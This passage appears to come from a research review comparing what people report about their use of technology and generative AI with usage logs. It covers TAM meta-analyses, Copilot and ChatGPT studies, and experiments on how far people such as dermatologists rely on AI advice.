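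Turner and colleagues found that intention to use a technology had a significant link with actual use in 90% of tests, usefulness in 75% and ease of use in 59%. Usefulness had a significant link with self-reported use in 78% of tests, but with computer-recorded use in only 53%. Ease of use had a significant link with computer-recorded use in 41% of tests, and in 30% when they left out the two studies by Davis and Venkatesh, who had developed the technology acceptance model.

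These percentages are shares of significant tests, not correlations, so 53% doesn't mean that usefulness accounts for about half of the variation in recorded use. It also doesn't mean that TAM works in half of all workplaces and fails in the rest, because whether a test is significant depends on the number of people in the study as well as the strength of the link. If the true correlation between usefulness and recorded use were a weak .16 everywhere, the link would be significant in about 23% of studies with 60 people, about half of studies with 150, and about 98% of studies with 600.

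The link between usefulness and use also depends on which other variables are in the analysis. In TAM, usefulness affects use through intention, so a regression that includes intention may show no significant separate link between usefulness and use, even if TAM is correct.

The numbers for recorded use also come from only eight or nine studies that used logs to test usefulness or ease. If nine studies count equally, a share of 53% is compatible with a true share from about 25% to 79%, and a share of 41% with one from about 17% to 71%. The first range just includes the 78% that Turner and colleagues found for reported use, so on this evidence alone, the drop from 78% to 53% could be due to chance.

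With so few studies, removing two can change the result a lot, as it did for ease of use. Davis and Venkatesh may have been more likely than others to measure ease soon after people started using a system, which is when it matters according to their own research. They may also have been more inclined than others to publish results that supported the model. We can't tell from the count which explanation is right. Even 30% is well above the 5% of tests expected to be significant by chance if ease were unrelated to recorded use, so there is probably some link, unless researchers left many failed tests unpublished.

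### The size of the link

Sharma and colleagues pooled correlations between usefulness and use to study method bias. Their meta-analysis covered 75 data sets from 50 publications up to 2004. They avoided the problem of mixed statistics by including only studies that reported a correlation or a figure they could convert into one. This let them estimate the average strength of the relationship, which a vote count can't do. The average correlation was .36, but the averages differed greatly between studies that measured use in different ways.

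| Measure of use | Example | Average correlation with usefulness | Variation in use accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer record | Logged time on the system | .16 | 3% |
| Reported amount | Hours spent on the system last week | .29 | 8% |
| Reported frequency on a labelled scale | From "not at all" to "very often" | .42 | 18% |
| Agreement with a statement | "I use the system regularly" | .59 | 35% |

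A correlation of .16 is of little help in predicting what one person will do. If ratings and use both follow a bell curve, about 55% of the people in the half of a workforce that rates a system as more useful will also be in the half that uses it more, compared with 50% if ratings were unrelated to use. With a correlation of .59, the figure would be about 70%.

A correlation of .16 would also explain why Turner and colleagues found that only 53% of tests with computer-recorded use were significant. The average study in the meta-analysis had 153 participants, and a study of that size would detect a true correlation of .16 about half the time. This agreement shouldn't be taken too seriously, because by the same reasoning almost every test with reported use should have been significant, and only 78% were. But it shows that the two reviews are compatible, and that a link that is weak everywhere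 could appear significant in some studies and not in others.

The figure of .16 is best treated as approximate, because fewer than 13 of the 75 data sets used logs and the researchers excluded the only negative correlation they found, −.32, as an outlier. Timing may also explain part of the difference between .16 and the other figures, since logs often cover weeks or months, while people usually complete a questionnaire in one sitting. Only three data sets had deliberately measured acceptance and use at different times, too few to test this. However, the three kinds of self-report, which differ much less in timing, stayed in the same order when Sharma and colleagues left out the logs.

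Random variation in computer logs, such as a week that includes a holiday or a deadline, lowers their correlations with other measures. If the true correlation were .29 and this variation were the only reason for observing .16, the reliability of the logs would have to be as low as about (.16 ÷ .29)² = .30. That is possible for a log of a few days, but it seems too low for one that adds up many weeks of use.

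Sharma and colleagues also estimated what the correlation would be with no method bias. They fitted a line to the correlations, ordered by how susceptible each measure of use was to bias, and read off the value at zero susceptibility. The estimate was between .15 and .20, but it fell to .01 when they adjusted for the type of publication, whether the participants were students, and which usefulness questions each study had asked. A correlation of .01 would mean that perceived usefulness has practically nothing to do with use. This second estimate is less convincing than the .16 from actual logs because it assumes that the categories of measurement are evenly spaced, when they had only ranked them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that the estimate needed further correction for measurement errors.

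Sharma and colleagues cite another meta-analysis, by Wu and Lederer, in which the correlation between usefulness and use did not depend on whether use was voluntary. This seems to count against explaining the weak link by compulsory use, which leaves opinions little influence. The result is surprising if the logs measure amount of use, but "voluntary" may be a poor description of most office software. For example, few employees can ignore email, even though few employers would punish them for it.

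Two further reviews compared intention with use. Wu (2009), in *Intention or Behavior, on Which Should Researchers Concentrate?*, found that usefulness and ease were more likely to predict intention than to predict use, and argued that researchers had been wrong to assume that whatever predicts one predicts the other. Wu and Du (2012), in *Toward a better understanding of behavioral intention and system usage constructs*, distinguished actual use, reported use and "assessed" use, in which people rate themselves as users. Intention correlated most with assessed use and least with actual use, and they concluded that intention is not a good surrogate for use.

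Sharma and colleagues found the same order for usefulness, but this isn't fully independent confirmation, since reviews of the same field tend to draw on many of the same studies. The order helps to interpret Turner and colleagues' finding that intention was significant in 90% of tests. Most of the 79 studies measured use by asking people, and people who have just said they plan to use a system are likely to say they use it. *Rethinking the Intention to Behavior Link in Information Technology Use*, a 2021 meta-analysis, notes that some studies find that intention influences use and others don't, and attributes the disagreement partly to differences in study design.

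### Use over time

Jacky Keung and colleagues used TAM at a small software firm that was considering a new tool for estimating project costs. The staff's answers indicated that the firm would adopt it. A year later, the researchers found that nobody was using it.

One case can't show how often this happens, but it points to a limitation that better measurement of use wouldn't remove. A correlation describes differences between people, so it can show that someone who rates a tool at six is likely to use it more than someone who rates it at four, but not whether either will use it much. To forecast adoption, a researcher would need to know what average score has been enough in similar firms, and studies of individual differences don't supply that threshold. If everyone at a firm rates a tool highly and then drops it, use doesn't vary, so no correlation can be calculated and the firm would contribute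 nothing to a meta-analysis like Sharma and colleagues'.

The year's delay also matters. People form their opinions of a new tool partly from a demonstration or a short trial, when somebody is on hand to help and the old way of working isn't taking up their attention. A person can sincerely rate the tool as useful then and still never find time to enter the data it needs.

Usage logs date every entry, so they can show how use changes over time. *A review on objective measurement of usage in technology acceptance studies* (Walldén, Mäkinen and Raisamo, 2016) found that TAM researchers seldom used logs, and that those who did used only a small part of the information and almost always ignored changes over time. Total hours can't distinguish someone who has accepted a program and uses it for an hour a week all year from someone who uses it for 52 hours in the first month and then abandons it.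 If TAM scores predict early experimentation better than lasting habits, a study that adds up use over the whole period will mix the two and may find only a weak link between scores and total use.

### Studies with stronger links

Some researchers have found that acceptance scores or self-reports match the logs fairly well. A 2007 replication of Straub and colleagues' 1995 study, using a web-based system instead of voice mail, confirmed that reported and recorded use are separate variables but found a stronger relationship between them than the original study did. This may be because people check voice mail briefly and out of habit, without noticing, and can more easily remember how much they use a website they visit for a purpose. The replication supports the milder conclusion that self-reports contain real information about use, but not enough to replace logs.

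A study of 62 health workers found moderate to strong correlations between acceptance scores and recorded use, a result more favourable to TAM itself. With a sample that small, if the observed correlation was .50, for example, the true one could plausibly be anywhere from .29 to .67. Even .29 is above Sharma and colleagues' average of .16, so sampling error alone doesn't easily explain the difference.

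Another possible explanation is that researchers are less likely to publish small studies with weak correlations, which are rarely significant, so mainly the strong results appear in print. Alternatively, TAM may really predict recorded use well in some settings, most likely where a system is new, people can do their jobs without it, and the log counts the activity that the questions ask about. An average correlation of .16 across email, voice mail and other office systems doesn't rule out such settings. A researcher who wants to use acceptance scores to predict who will open a particular program can check the scores against that program's log.

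## What people say about their AI use compared with what they do

Chatbots store conversations and office programs log the use of their AI features, so researchers can compare what people say about using AI with what they typed and when. In several comparisons, people used AI more than others said they would, or left some uses out of their reports. Few studies have collected both beliefs and logs from the same people, so it is less clear whether those who think AI is useful and easy to use also use it more. Most logs also record only that someone opened the tool, not whether they accepted its answer.

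### Predicted and actual use on simple tasks

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 people and preregistered them by publishing their plans before collecting the data. They wrote an easy and a difficult version of 12 types of task, such as naming one Olympic medallist or five, and adding two numbers or seven. People can finish each of the 24 tasks alone in under five minutes.

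In the first study, 498 American adults each did four tasks. Below the answer box was a chatbot, which they could ignore. People in a separate sample read the tasks and said whether they would prefer to do them alone or with AI.

| Tasks | Said they would prefer to use AI | Used AI |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 33% | 47% |
| Easy variants | 20% | 38% |
| Difficult variants | 46% | 57% |

Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of people given that task did. About 21% asked the chatbot which day comes two days after Monday.

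Yu and colleagues call the figures in the middle column predictions, but respondents stated a preference. Someone may prefer to add two numbers in their head and still use a chatbot that is already on the page. One participant in the third study said, "I used AI because it was there." Part of the gap may therefore come from the chatbot's convenience, which people reading a description of the task had little reason to consider.

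The two samples also contained different people. Yu and colleagues chose this design because people who have just stated a preference may try to act consistently with it. The gap between the two groups therefore can't show how wrong any one person was about themselves. Suppose three people expect to use AI on 10%, 30% and 60% of tasks, an average of 33%. If they then use it on 24%, 44% and 74%, the average is 47% and they rank in the same order as they expected. The average would still be 47% if the first person used it on 74% and the third on 24%, which would reverse the order.

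The Technology Acceptance Model predicts that people with stronger intentions to use a system will use it more than people with weaker ones. The gap between 33% and 47% could occur whether or not that is true. The gap matters more to someone who wants to forecast total use, such as a firm deciding how many licences to buy, because a survey of preferences would have given too low a figure.

For these percentages, Yu and colleagues counted anyone who sent at least one prompt as having used AI on a task. Some participants only wanted to check an answer they already had, and asked, for example, whether Simone Biles was an Olympic medallist. Others were curious about what the chatbot would write. Someone who read the chatbot's answer but submitted a different one would also count as a user.

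### Expected and actual savings

The second study compared the time and effort that people expected AI to save with what it actually saved. On average, people expected a task to take 97.1 seconds alone and 41.4 seconds with AI, a saving of 55.7 seconds. To measure the real saving, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned 1,001 people, 307 of whom had also made predictions, to do tasks alone or with AI. Tasks took an average of 93.7 seconds alone and 86.2 seconds with AI, a saving of 7.5 seconds, which is small enough to be due to chance.

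AI made people slower on the easy variants, at 70.2 seconds compared with 60.2 without it. Across all tasks, people spent an average of 48.7 seconds on the prompt alone, longer than they had expected the whole task to take with AI. AI saved more than a minute on writing a longer product review but added about half a minute to naming an Olympic medallist.

People also overestimated how much effort AI would save, but it did save some. On a seven-point scale of mental effort, they expected a reduction of 0.90 points and the actual reduction was 0.62. In the first study, by contrast, people who used AI reported slightly more effort than those who didn't (2.11 compared with 1.99). But participants in that study chose whether to use AI, and may have turned to the chatbot when they found a task hard. The second study is better evidence on this point because it assigned people at random.

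Expected time savings are a large part of perceived usefulness, so these results suggest that people can rate AI as useful for a task when it isn't. Benbasat and Barki wanted TAM researchers to check for this possibility. The error doesn't count against TAM as a theory of use, because a mistaken belief that AI is faster can lead someone to use it just as a correct one can. In the third study, people who thought the tasks were faster to do alone were less likely to use AI, as TAM would predict. However, they gave that opinion after choosing whether to use AI, and some may have been justifying their choice.

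People predicted the effort of working with AI almost perfectly (1.76 expected, 1.74 actual) but overestimated the effort of working without it (2.66 expected, 2.36 actual). TAM's measure of ease would miss this error because Davis's ease-of-use statements cover only the system. People could answer every one of them accurately and still use AI too much because they thought working without it was harder than it is. Their predictions of how long they would take were about right for working alone but badly wrong for working with AI.

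### One use leading to another

The third study found that, over a short period, experience with AI reinforced these mistakes. Yu and colleagues had some of its 592 participants do two tasks with AI and others do two tasks alone, while a third group only filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then got two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had been made to use AI earlier chose it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Those who had worked alone chose AI no less often than the questionnaire group, so the difference came from the earlier use of AI.

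The people who had used AI also agreed less strongly that the tasks were faster to do alone. Yu and colleagues see a risk of a feedback loop, in which using AI makes it seem faster and so leads to more use. The Automation Acceptance Model includes a similar loop, but there it gives users a chance to correct their beliefs. Other explanations are possible. People may have carried on with what they were doing, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, or have taken the instruction to use AI as a hint that the researchers approved of it. The study was a single session, so it can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

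A difference of 17 percentage points from two short tasks is still a reason to be cautious about predicting use from a questionnaire. People's tendency to open a chatbot changed within five minutes, while their general comfort with technology presumably stayed the same.

### Surveys compared with chat histories

Outside experiments, researchers can ask people how they use a chatbot and then look at exported conversations. In the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, Voncken (2025) compared survey answers from 24 people with 24 donated ChatGPT histories. The survey questions covered things the histories could show, such as sessions per week and typical prompt length.

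The survey answers roughly matched the histories on how much people used ChatGPT, but not on how they used it. Sessions per day and minutes per session were similar in the two groups, though the survey group reported about 2.5 more sessions a week than the histories contained. But paragraph-length prompts were 54 percentage points more common in the survey answers than in the histories, and one-line prompts were 42 points less common. The histories also covered a median of four kinds of task, compared with two in the survey. Coding and translation accounted for much of the difference.

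With 24 people in each group, a difference between two percentages near 50% has a margin of error of about 28 points either way. The differences in prompt length are larger than that, but the agreement on amount of use is only approximate. Voncken did not link anyone's answers to their history, so this study also compares only groups. A close match between averages can hide large individual errors, as it did in the 1996 study of managers' computer use.

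The questions themselves may also cause some of the mismatch. Someone asked about their main uses of ChatGPT could reasonably leave out a translation they needed twice. Voncken suggests that people easily overlook short, back-and-forth exchanges. This would matter for research on reliance because users often question an answer or ask for a correction in short follow-ups.

Students in an experiment at Middlebury College also didn't report some of the ways they used AI, and in this study the reports and the logs came from the same group. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. They let a randomly chosen subset use AI and gave those students a ChatGPT account. The table gives the percentage of these students who used AI for each purpose.

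| Purpose | In the logs | In students' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 56% | 46% |
| Drafting text | 29% | 17% |
| Editing text | 23% | 14% |

Every use was more common in the logs than in the students' reports. The largest relative gap was for drafting, where the reports missed about two-fifths of the students whose logs showed it. The researchers had told these students that using AI was completely allowed, so they had no penalty to fear. They may still have been reluctant to say that ChatGPT wrote part of their essay, or may not have thought of a few borrowed sentences as drafting. A language model sorted the logged prompts into categories, and some of its labels would differ from the students' own.

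Rare uses are probably the hardest to report. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, studied paid research participants on the platform Prolific. Of 504 participants asked directly, 11% said they had ever used AI to help complete a study. The donated ChatGPT histories of 408 others, who all used ChatGPT at least weekly, showed that 68% had done so.

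Differences between the samples explain only part of the gap. About 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If the donors were typical of weekly users and nobody else had ever used AI on a study, the true figure for the surveyed group would be 0.63 × 0.68, or about 43%. Embarrassment doesn't seem to explain the rest. Sehgal and colleagues also asked people how many statements on a list were true of them, but not which ones. The estimate rose only to 14%, a difference that could be due to chance.

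Forgetting is more plausible, because the donors had made an average of about 1,750 submissions each and AI had helped with only 1% of the total. Someone who asked ChatGPT one question during one study two years ago might honestly answer that they never had. The 68% is also sensitive to mistakes by the language model that classified the conversations, because each person had so many submissions and a single false match would count a non-user as a user.

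Yu and colleagues recruited from the same platform, and their participants used AI on 47% of tasks. Lack of interest in AI can't explain why the 1% figure is so much lower, because it comes from people who all used ChatGPT regularly. Participants in Yu's study had a chatbot on the page and were allowed to use it, while those in the 1% group had to open a separate program, for studies that sometimes prohibited it. The same person could rate AI as equally useful in both situations.

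Answers about how often people use AI are hard to compare when questionnaires define the scale differently. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) describes a software firm where ten versions of a questionnaire defined the top score of 5 as using AI on most working days, while an eleventh defined it as more than once a day. About 55% of people who answered the ten versions scored 4 or 5, compared with 94% of those who answered the eleventh. Without logs, it is impossible to tell how much of this gap came from differences in how the teams used AI. People may also judge their use against what they think they ought to be doing. *Beyond Training* (2025), a study of Copilot in a large company, found that users often felt they underused it, and recommended checking this impression against usage data.

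### When the log is wrong too

Comparisons of reported and logged use depend heavily on what counts as use. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025) studied a WhatsApp chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone, analysing 40,350 questions that 469 teachers sent over 17 months. In a survey at some of these teachers' schools, 77% of respondents said they consulted the chatbot for information about teaching. According to the logs, 53% used it on at least one day in every 30 on average.

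The survey figure doesn't refer to any particular period, so what looks like exaggeration may not be. Teachers who asked a question every two months could truthfully say they consulted the chatbot, but they would not be counted in the 53%. All 469 had used it at least once after their training day, because Björkegren and colleagues included only people who had.

In the final survey, 40% of respondents said they had let other teachers use the chatbot on their phones, which the logs did not show. The logs would attribute those teachers' questions to the phone's owner, who might appear to be a heavy user while relying on the chatbot very little, and the borrowers would not appear at all. Any correlation between a teacher's comfort score and the phone's log would therefore partly reflect colleagues' use, although comparisons of self-reports with logs usually treat the log as accurate.

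### Beliefs as predictors of recorded use

To test the technology acceptance model on AI, researchers need to know whether people who think a tool is more useful or easier to use also use it more, as measured by logs. The large workplace trials seem ideal for this because they recorded use automatically and let people choose whether to use the tool.

The largest study, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), reports a trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. About half of them received Copilot for six months. Workers with access used it in an average of 41% of weeks; 10% never opened it, and 1.6% used it every week.

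Dillon and colleagues tested what accounted for these differences. Workers' behavior before the trial, such as how many emails they read and how long they spent in meetings, explained 11.8% of the variation in use. Which firm they worked for explained 25.6%. At one firm, workers used Copilot in 6% of weeks on average, and at another in 75%. The predictors included no survey of beliefs, so the trial did not test whether perceived usefulness, perceived ease of use or comfort with technology predicted use.

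Beliefs could still explain some of the variation, since firm, earlier behaviour and the share of coworkers who had Copilot together explained only 29.5% of it. Beliefs might also be part of the firm effect, if good training at one company convinced most of its staff that Copilot was useful. But Dillon and colleagues suggest that training and management may explain the differences between firms, and a questionnaire about individuals' own comfort would not measure either directly.

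A trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for programmers, did ask about beliefs. In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) surveyed engineers at a large software company, gave some who had not used Copilot access to it for three weeks, and then surveyed them again. They had automatic records of coding activity, such as code changes and time spent programming, but relied on daily diaries and a closing question to measure use of Copilot itself. They report no test of whether engineers' initial beliefs predicted their later use of Copilot.

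The trial does give evidence that using a tool can make it seem more useful. Among engineers who received access, average agreement that AI coding tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51 out of 5, and agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61. Trust did not change significantly. A correlation between perceived usefulness and use in an ordinary survey may therefore partly reflect the effect of use on belief. The measured increases may be somewhat too large, because the analysis left out people who did not follow their instructions, including engineers who had access and never tried the tool.

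The first survey had a similar pattern. Among engineers who had used Copilot, 86% considered AI coding tools useful, compared with 44% of the others, but only about 20% of each group trusted the code. Many engineers evidently found the tools worth using even though they did not trust the output. A usefulness score could help identify who uses the tools, but it would be a poor guide to how much of the code they accept unchecked.

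Contractor and Reyes come closer to a direct test by checking which survey answers predicted whether students who were allowed to use AI sent at least one prompt. Frequent earlier use of AI for academic work was the strongest predictor. When the researchers analyzed self-rated proficiency alone, students who rated themselves as more proficient with AI were also more likely to use it. The benefits students saw in AI were not significantly linked to use.

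This result is weak evidence against perceived usefulness as a predictor of use. If the AI group had about 105 students, it was probably too small to detect a correlation of .16, the average that Sharma and colleagues found between usefulness and computer-recorded use. The result for proficiency is closer to this report's topic, because people who feel proficient with AI are probably also comfortable with it. But practice may explain that result, since someone who uses AI every week is likely to feel proficient and to use it again.

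Yu and colleagues found a clearer link between attitude and use. Participants who scored higher on the four-item AI Attitude Scale were more likely to use the chatbot. If the published coefficient of 0.26 is a change in log-odds for each point on the ten-point scale, a score four points higher would correspond to using AI on about 60% of tasks rather than 35%. Each item also predicted use on its own, including the one about AI improving the person's work. The item about planning to use AI, which is closest to behavioural intention, had the smallest coefficient (0.19), though the others were only slightly larger.

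The order of events is a problem here too, because participants completed the scale after the tasks, and those who had just found the chatbot helpful might have rated AI more highly. The same study found no link between use and the need for cognition, the trait on which Franke and colleagues based their affinity scale. Affinity could still be linked to use, since enjoying hard problems is not the same as enjoying new devices.

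Before teachers in Sierra Leone received the chatbot, researchers measured how often they used WhatsApp. Teachers who used WhatsApp more often later used the chatbot more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Frequent WhatsApp use is at best a rough sign of comfort with technology, and here it could simply mean that teachers already had the app that ran the chatbot open.

| Study | Survey answers | Recorded outcome | Link |
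|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Attitude to AI, after the tasks | At least one prompt | Positive |
| Contractor and Reyes | Perceived benefits of AI | At least one prompt | Not significant |
| Contractor and Reyes | Self-rated proficiency with AI | At least one prompt | Positive when tested alone |
| Björkegren and colleagues | Earlier WhatsApp use | Amount of chatbot use | Positive, not significant |
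| Dillon and colleagues | None among the predictors | Weeks with any Copilot use | Not tested |
| Butler and colleagues | Liking, usefulness and trust | Coding activity, not Copilot use | Not tested |

Better tests are technically possible. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people donated their conversations and answered a survey. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), researchers matched users' answers on an 11-question survey with their accounts. Those surveys had other purposes, but a researcher could add Davis's items or an affinity scale to either design.

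### Accepting the answer

All the recorded outcomes in the table measure activity, not whether people accepted an answer. A few studies come closer to measuring this. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with Alibaba's customer service agents, counted an agent as having used the AI assistant in a chat only if the agent adopted all or part of its suggestion. By this measure, 17.9% of the agents with access never used the assistant and 6.2% used it in every chat.

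Someone who read every suggestion and rejected them all would count as a non-user at Alibaba but as a user on every task in Yu and colleagues' study. Both definitions are reasonable, but a comfort score that predicted one kind of use might be unrelated to the other. The Alibaba measure is closer to reliance, although it has the same weaknesses as an agreement rate.

The Middlebury essays allow a rough comparison of the two stages. Permission to use AI raised the share of students who opened ChatGPT by 66 percentage points and the share of essay text that a detection program classified as AI-generated by 22 points. Many students evidently opened the chatbot without handing in much of its text. They may still have relied on it in other ways, for instance by believing and paraphrasing its explanation of gene editing.

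In *A closer look at how experience, task domain, and self-confidence influence reliance*, Jessup, Alarcon and colleagues (2024) measured both people's intention to rely on an algorithm and their actual reliance on it. The 347 participants made forecasts about used-car sales, college grades or proposed changes to software, with a statistical model available to help. Participants' self-confidence and the subject of the forecast affected both intention and reliance. Experience with the model affected neither, although earlier research had found that people relied on a forecasting algorithm less after experience with it.

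The results for intention and behaviour were thus similar, which is encouraging for researchers who can measure only intention. But two outcomes can share a cause without predicting each other well. If self-confidence correlated .5 with each and nothing else connected them, intention and behaviour would correlate only .5 × .5 = .25. The result also suggests that a person's confidence in a particular task deserves as much attention as their comfort with technology. (Experiments on advice-taking have tested traits of both kinds.)

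The absence of an effect of experience is compatible with Yu and colleagues' finding that participants used AI more after having to use it twice, because the two studies measured different things. People can become more likely to open a chatbot without becoming more willing to follow a forecast.

Willingness also depends on what the AI would do. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, tested whether people who prefer a particular AI adviser would also let it write or act for them. They measured the values of 121 people and gave each person three advisers for eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended the choice that fitted the person's values, for reasons that also fitted them. Another recommended the same choice for different reasons. The third used the person's values to argue for the opposite choice. For example, it might tell someone who values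 friendship over achievement to miss a friend's birthday party and prepare for work, because a good friend shouldn't overextend themselves.

When participants chose which adviser they would want to ask, they picked the third adviser in 40% of cases and the other two in 31% and 29%. They then considered new tasks, such as replying to a hostile comment or screening job candidates, and could also choose no adviser. The third adviser's lead disappeared, and none of the three was reliably ahead for any task.

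| Role | Share of choices in which participants picked no adviser |
|---|---|
| Consult it | 12% |
| Let it draft a message for review | 27% |
| Let it act on their behalf | 38% |

The comparison between consulting and acting is the most informative because both questions covered the same six tasks. Drafting involved different situations, so its place in the middle may partly reflect the tasks. It is harder to tell why the favourite adviser lost its position. Participants had read the advisers' replies to the dilemmas but had to imagine how the advisers would handle the new tasks. Their preferences may have changed because the role changed or because they had less information about how the advisers would respond.

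A survey item such as "I intend to use this AI system" could refer to any of the three roles. Two people could agree with it equally strongly even if one means they would ask the system for an opinion and the other means they would let it send the reply. The second person would be relying on the system much more, because an agent that acts alone gives its user no answer to accept or reject.

Every choice in this study was hypothetical, and no adviser gave advice, drafted anything or took any action. Participants' refusals to let an adviser act may therefore predict behaviour no better than the answers of the people who said they would not use AI to find another word for "enjoy". Participants picked an adviser in 88% of the choices about consulting, but they were agreeing only to hear its advice. The study set no right answers, so there was no way to judge whether following that advice would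 be a mistake.

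## Experiments on who follows AI advice

In an advice experiment, researchers know what a person thought before seeing the AI's answer, what the person did afterwards, and usually which answer was right. Usage logs rarely contain all three. Several research teams have also given participants a questionnaire about comfort with technology to test whether the scores predict reliance. Affinity for technology interaction was associated with greater trust in the AI in one experiment but not in two others, and it did not predict reliance in either of two experiments that tested the link directly. Self-rated knowledge of AI predicted reliance in one experiment, but the task had no right answer. People's confidence in their own answer to the specific question predicted reliance better than these questionnaire scores did.

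### Paintings and skin lesions

In *Psychological traits and appropriate reliance*, Küper and Krämer had 250 people sort images of artworks into art periods with AI advice. Three traits predicted how much participants trusted the AI: affinity for technology, control beliefs (a person's sense of mastery over technology) and propensity to trust (a general tendency to trust rather than an opinion of one system). Trust in turn affected reliance.

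These are the two links that the trust mechanism needs, though even two real links could leave affinity with very little influence on reliance.

Küper and colleagues later tested the same traits in their 223 dermatologists, recruited by email from a German professional association. The dermatologists had about 15 years' experience on average and took part without pay. For each of 24 skin lesions, they set a slider between 0 (definitely benign) and 100 (definitely malignant), saw a simulated AI's rating on the same scale, and could then move the slider. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate and made it wrong on 5 randomly chosen lesions.

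The dermatologists hardly moved. The table covers the cases in which either the dermatologist's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both.

| | AI right, dermatologist first wrong | AI wrong, dermatologist first right |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,384 | 569 |
| Counted as following the AI | 139 (10.0%) | 82 (14.4%) |
| Counted as not following it | 1,245 (90.0%) | 487 (85.6%) |

Relative AI reliance was therefore 10.0% and relative self-reliance 85.6%. Across all 5,352 classifications, the dermatologists corrected 142 wrong answers after seeing the advice and changed 88 right ones to wrong. Their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 64.9%, but would have reached 79% if they had adopted every AI answer.

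The two percentages in the table are a poor measure of how well the dermatologists told good advice from bad. They seem to show that the dermatologists followed wrong advice more readily than right advice, but Küper and colleagues report that the weight of advice was slightly higher when the AI was right. The scoring may explain the conflict. An answer counted as right only if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one, so any answer above 40 and up to 60 was wrong. Suppose a dermatologist puts a malignant lesion at 65, sees the AI's mistaken 20, and moves to 58. The answer still leans towards malignant but now counts as wrong. Another dermatologist puts a malignant lesion at 35, sees the AI's correct 80, and moves to 42, which is still wrong. Both have a weight of advice of 0.16, but only the first dermatologist's score changes.

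The results for trust were much like those in the art experiment. Dermatologists who scored one point higher on the five-point trust scale had a relative AI reliance about 5 percentage points higher and a relative self-reliance about 7 points lower. Those who trusted the system more benefited more from its correct answers but were also misled more by its wrong ones. But participants rated their trust after working with the system, so some may have reported trust because they had just followed it.

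Trust had a smaller effect on reliance than the article suggests. Küper and colleagues report that trust explained 5.8% of the variance in weight of advice and 24.1% of the variance in relative AI reliance, but the second figure doesn't match their test statistic. An F value of 13.9 with 1 and 222 degrees of freedom gives 13.9 ÷ (13.9 + 222) = .059, or about 6%. The square root of .059 is .24, so they probably reported the correlation as a share of variance. Their 21% figure for relative self-reliance has the same problem and should be about 4%.

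Neither measure of comfort predicted reliance. Each additional point on the six-point affinity scale was associated with a 0.013 lower weight of advice (P = .37), and each additional point on the control-beliefs scale with a 0.026 lower weight (P = .20). Judging from the P value, the plausible range for the affinity effect is about −0.04 to +0.02. Each additional point of trust was associated with a 0.05 higher weight of advice, so a positive effect of that size is unlikely for affinity. Affinity and control beliefs did not predict trust either. Propensity to trust did, and it also predicted reliance through trust. Through this path, each additional point of propensity to trust was associated with about 2.5 percentage points more relative AI reliance and 3 percentage points less relative self-reliance.

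These analyses test the trust mechanism better than they test skill at catching the AI's errors. For the two relative measures, the article reports only the part of affinity's effect that passes through trust. A dermatologist who knew a lot about software might have caught more errors without trusting the AI any less, and these two results would miss that. The result for weight of advice covers affinity's whole effect, but it combines cases where the AI's advice was right with cases where it was wrong.

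The researchers had preregistered a single model containing all the traits, but it fitted the data poorly, so they analysed each trait separately instead. Because propensity to trust and medical experience were related to each other, separate analyses can't show what each contributes. The change matters little for affinity, which predicted nothing even on its own.

### Why the two results differ

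Küper and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to expertise. Someone who can't tell a Baroque painting from a Rococo one has to rely largely on their opinion of the adviser, which their feelings about technology may influence, whereas a dermatologist can look at the lesion. More experienced dermatologists tended to trust the AI less and rely on it less, which is consistent with this explanation.

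The stakes might also matter, since a missed melanoma can be fatal, unlike a misdated painting. But no patient's treatment depended on the dermatologists' answers in the online study, so any effect of the stakes would have come from professional habit. The experiments also differed in task, type of participant and average trust, which was lower among dermatologists, so comparing them can't isolate any one cause.

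The results may not conflict, because a link can have the same true size in two samples and be statistically significant in only one. Among dermatologists, each additional point of affinity was associated with 0.055 points more trust, with a plausible range of roughly −0.07 to 0.18. A modest positive link would fit that range and might also fit the art experiment.

Expertise also doesn't fully explain when affinity matters, because affinity has failed to predict trust among lay people. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports an experiment in which 249 people recruited online, with no special training, solved logic problems with an AI that was right on four of every six. Affinity had no significant relationship with trust in the AI (F = 1.22, P = .271) and accounted for about 0.4% of the variation in it, compared with about 4% for propensity to trust. Anyone can try to reason through a logic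 problem, so perhaps affinity matters only when people have almost no basis for an answer of their own.

Propensity to trust did not correlate significantly with any of the reliance measures in the logic experiment. A trait can thus predict what people say about an AI system without predicting how they use its answers, even in the same group on the same day. This is a reason not to treat the link between affinity and trust in the art experiment as a link between affinity and reliance.

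Both Küper experiments treated the traits as predictors and trust as a mediator. Neither tested whether comfort with technology moderated the effect of the AI's accuracy on what people did. Küper and colleagues did test one moderator, the dermatologists' confidence in their first answer, and found that it did not change the link between trust and reliance.

### Affinity and switching in 2,669 disagreements

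Kornowicz and Thommes (2024), in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, compared affinity directly with behaviour. They asked 216 British adults to judge whether patients had cardiovascular disease and whether home teams had won football matches, with 20 cases of each kind and £0.20 for every right answer. Participants answered first and saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted them. They switched to the AI's answer in 45% of the 2,669 instances where it did.

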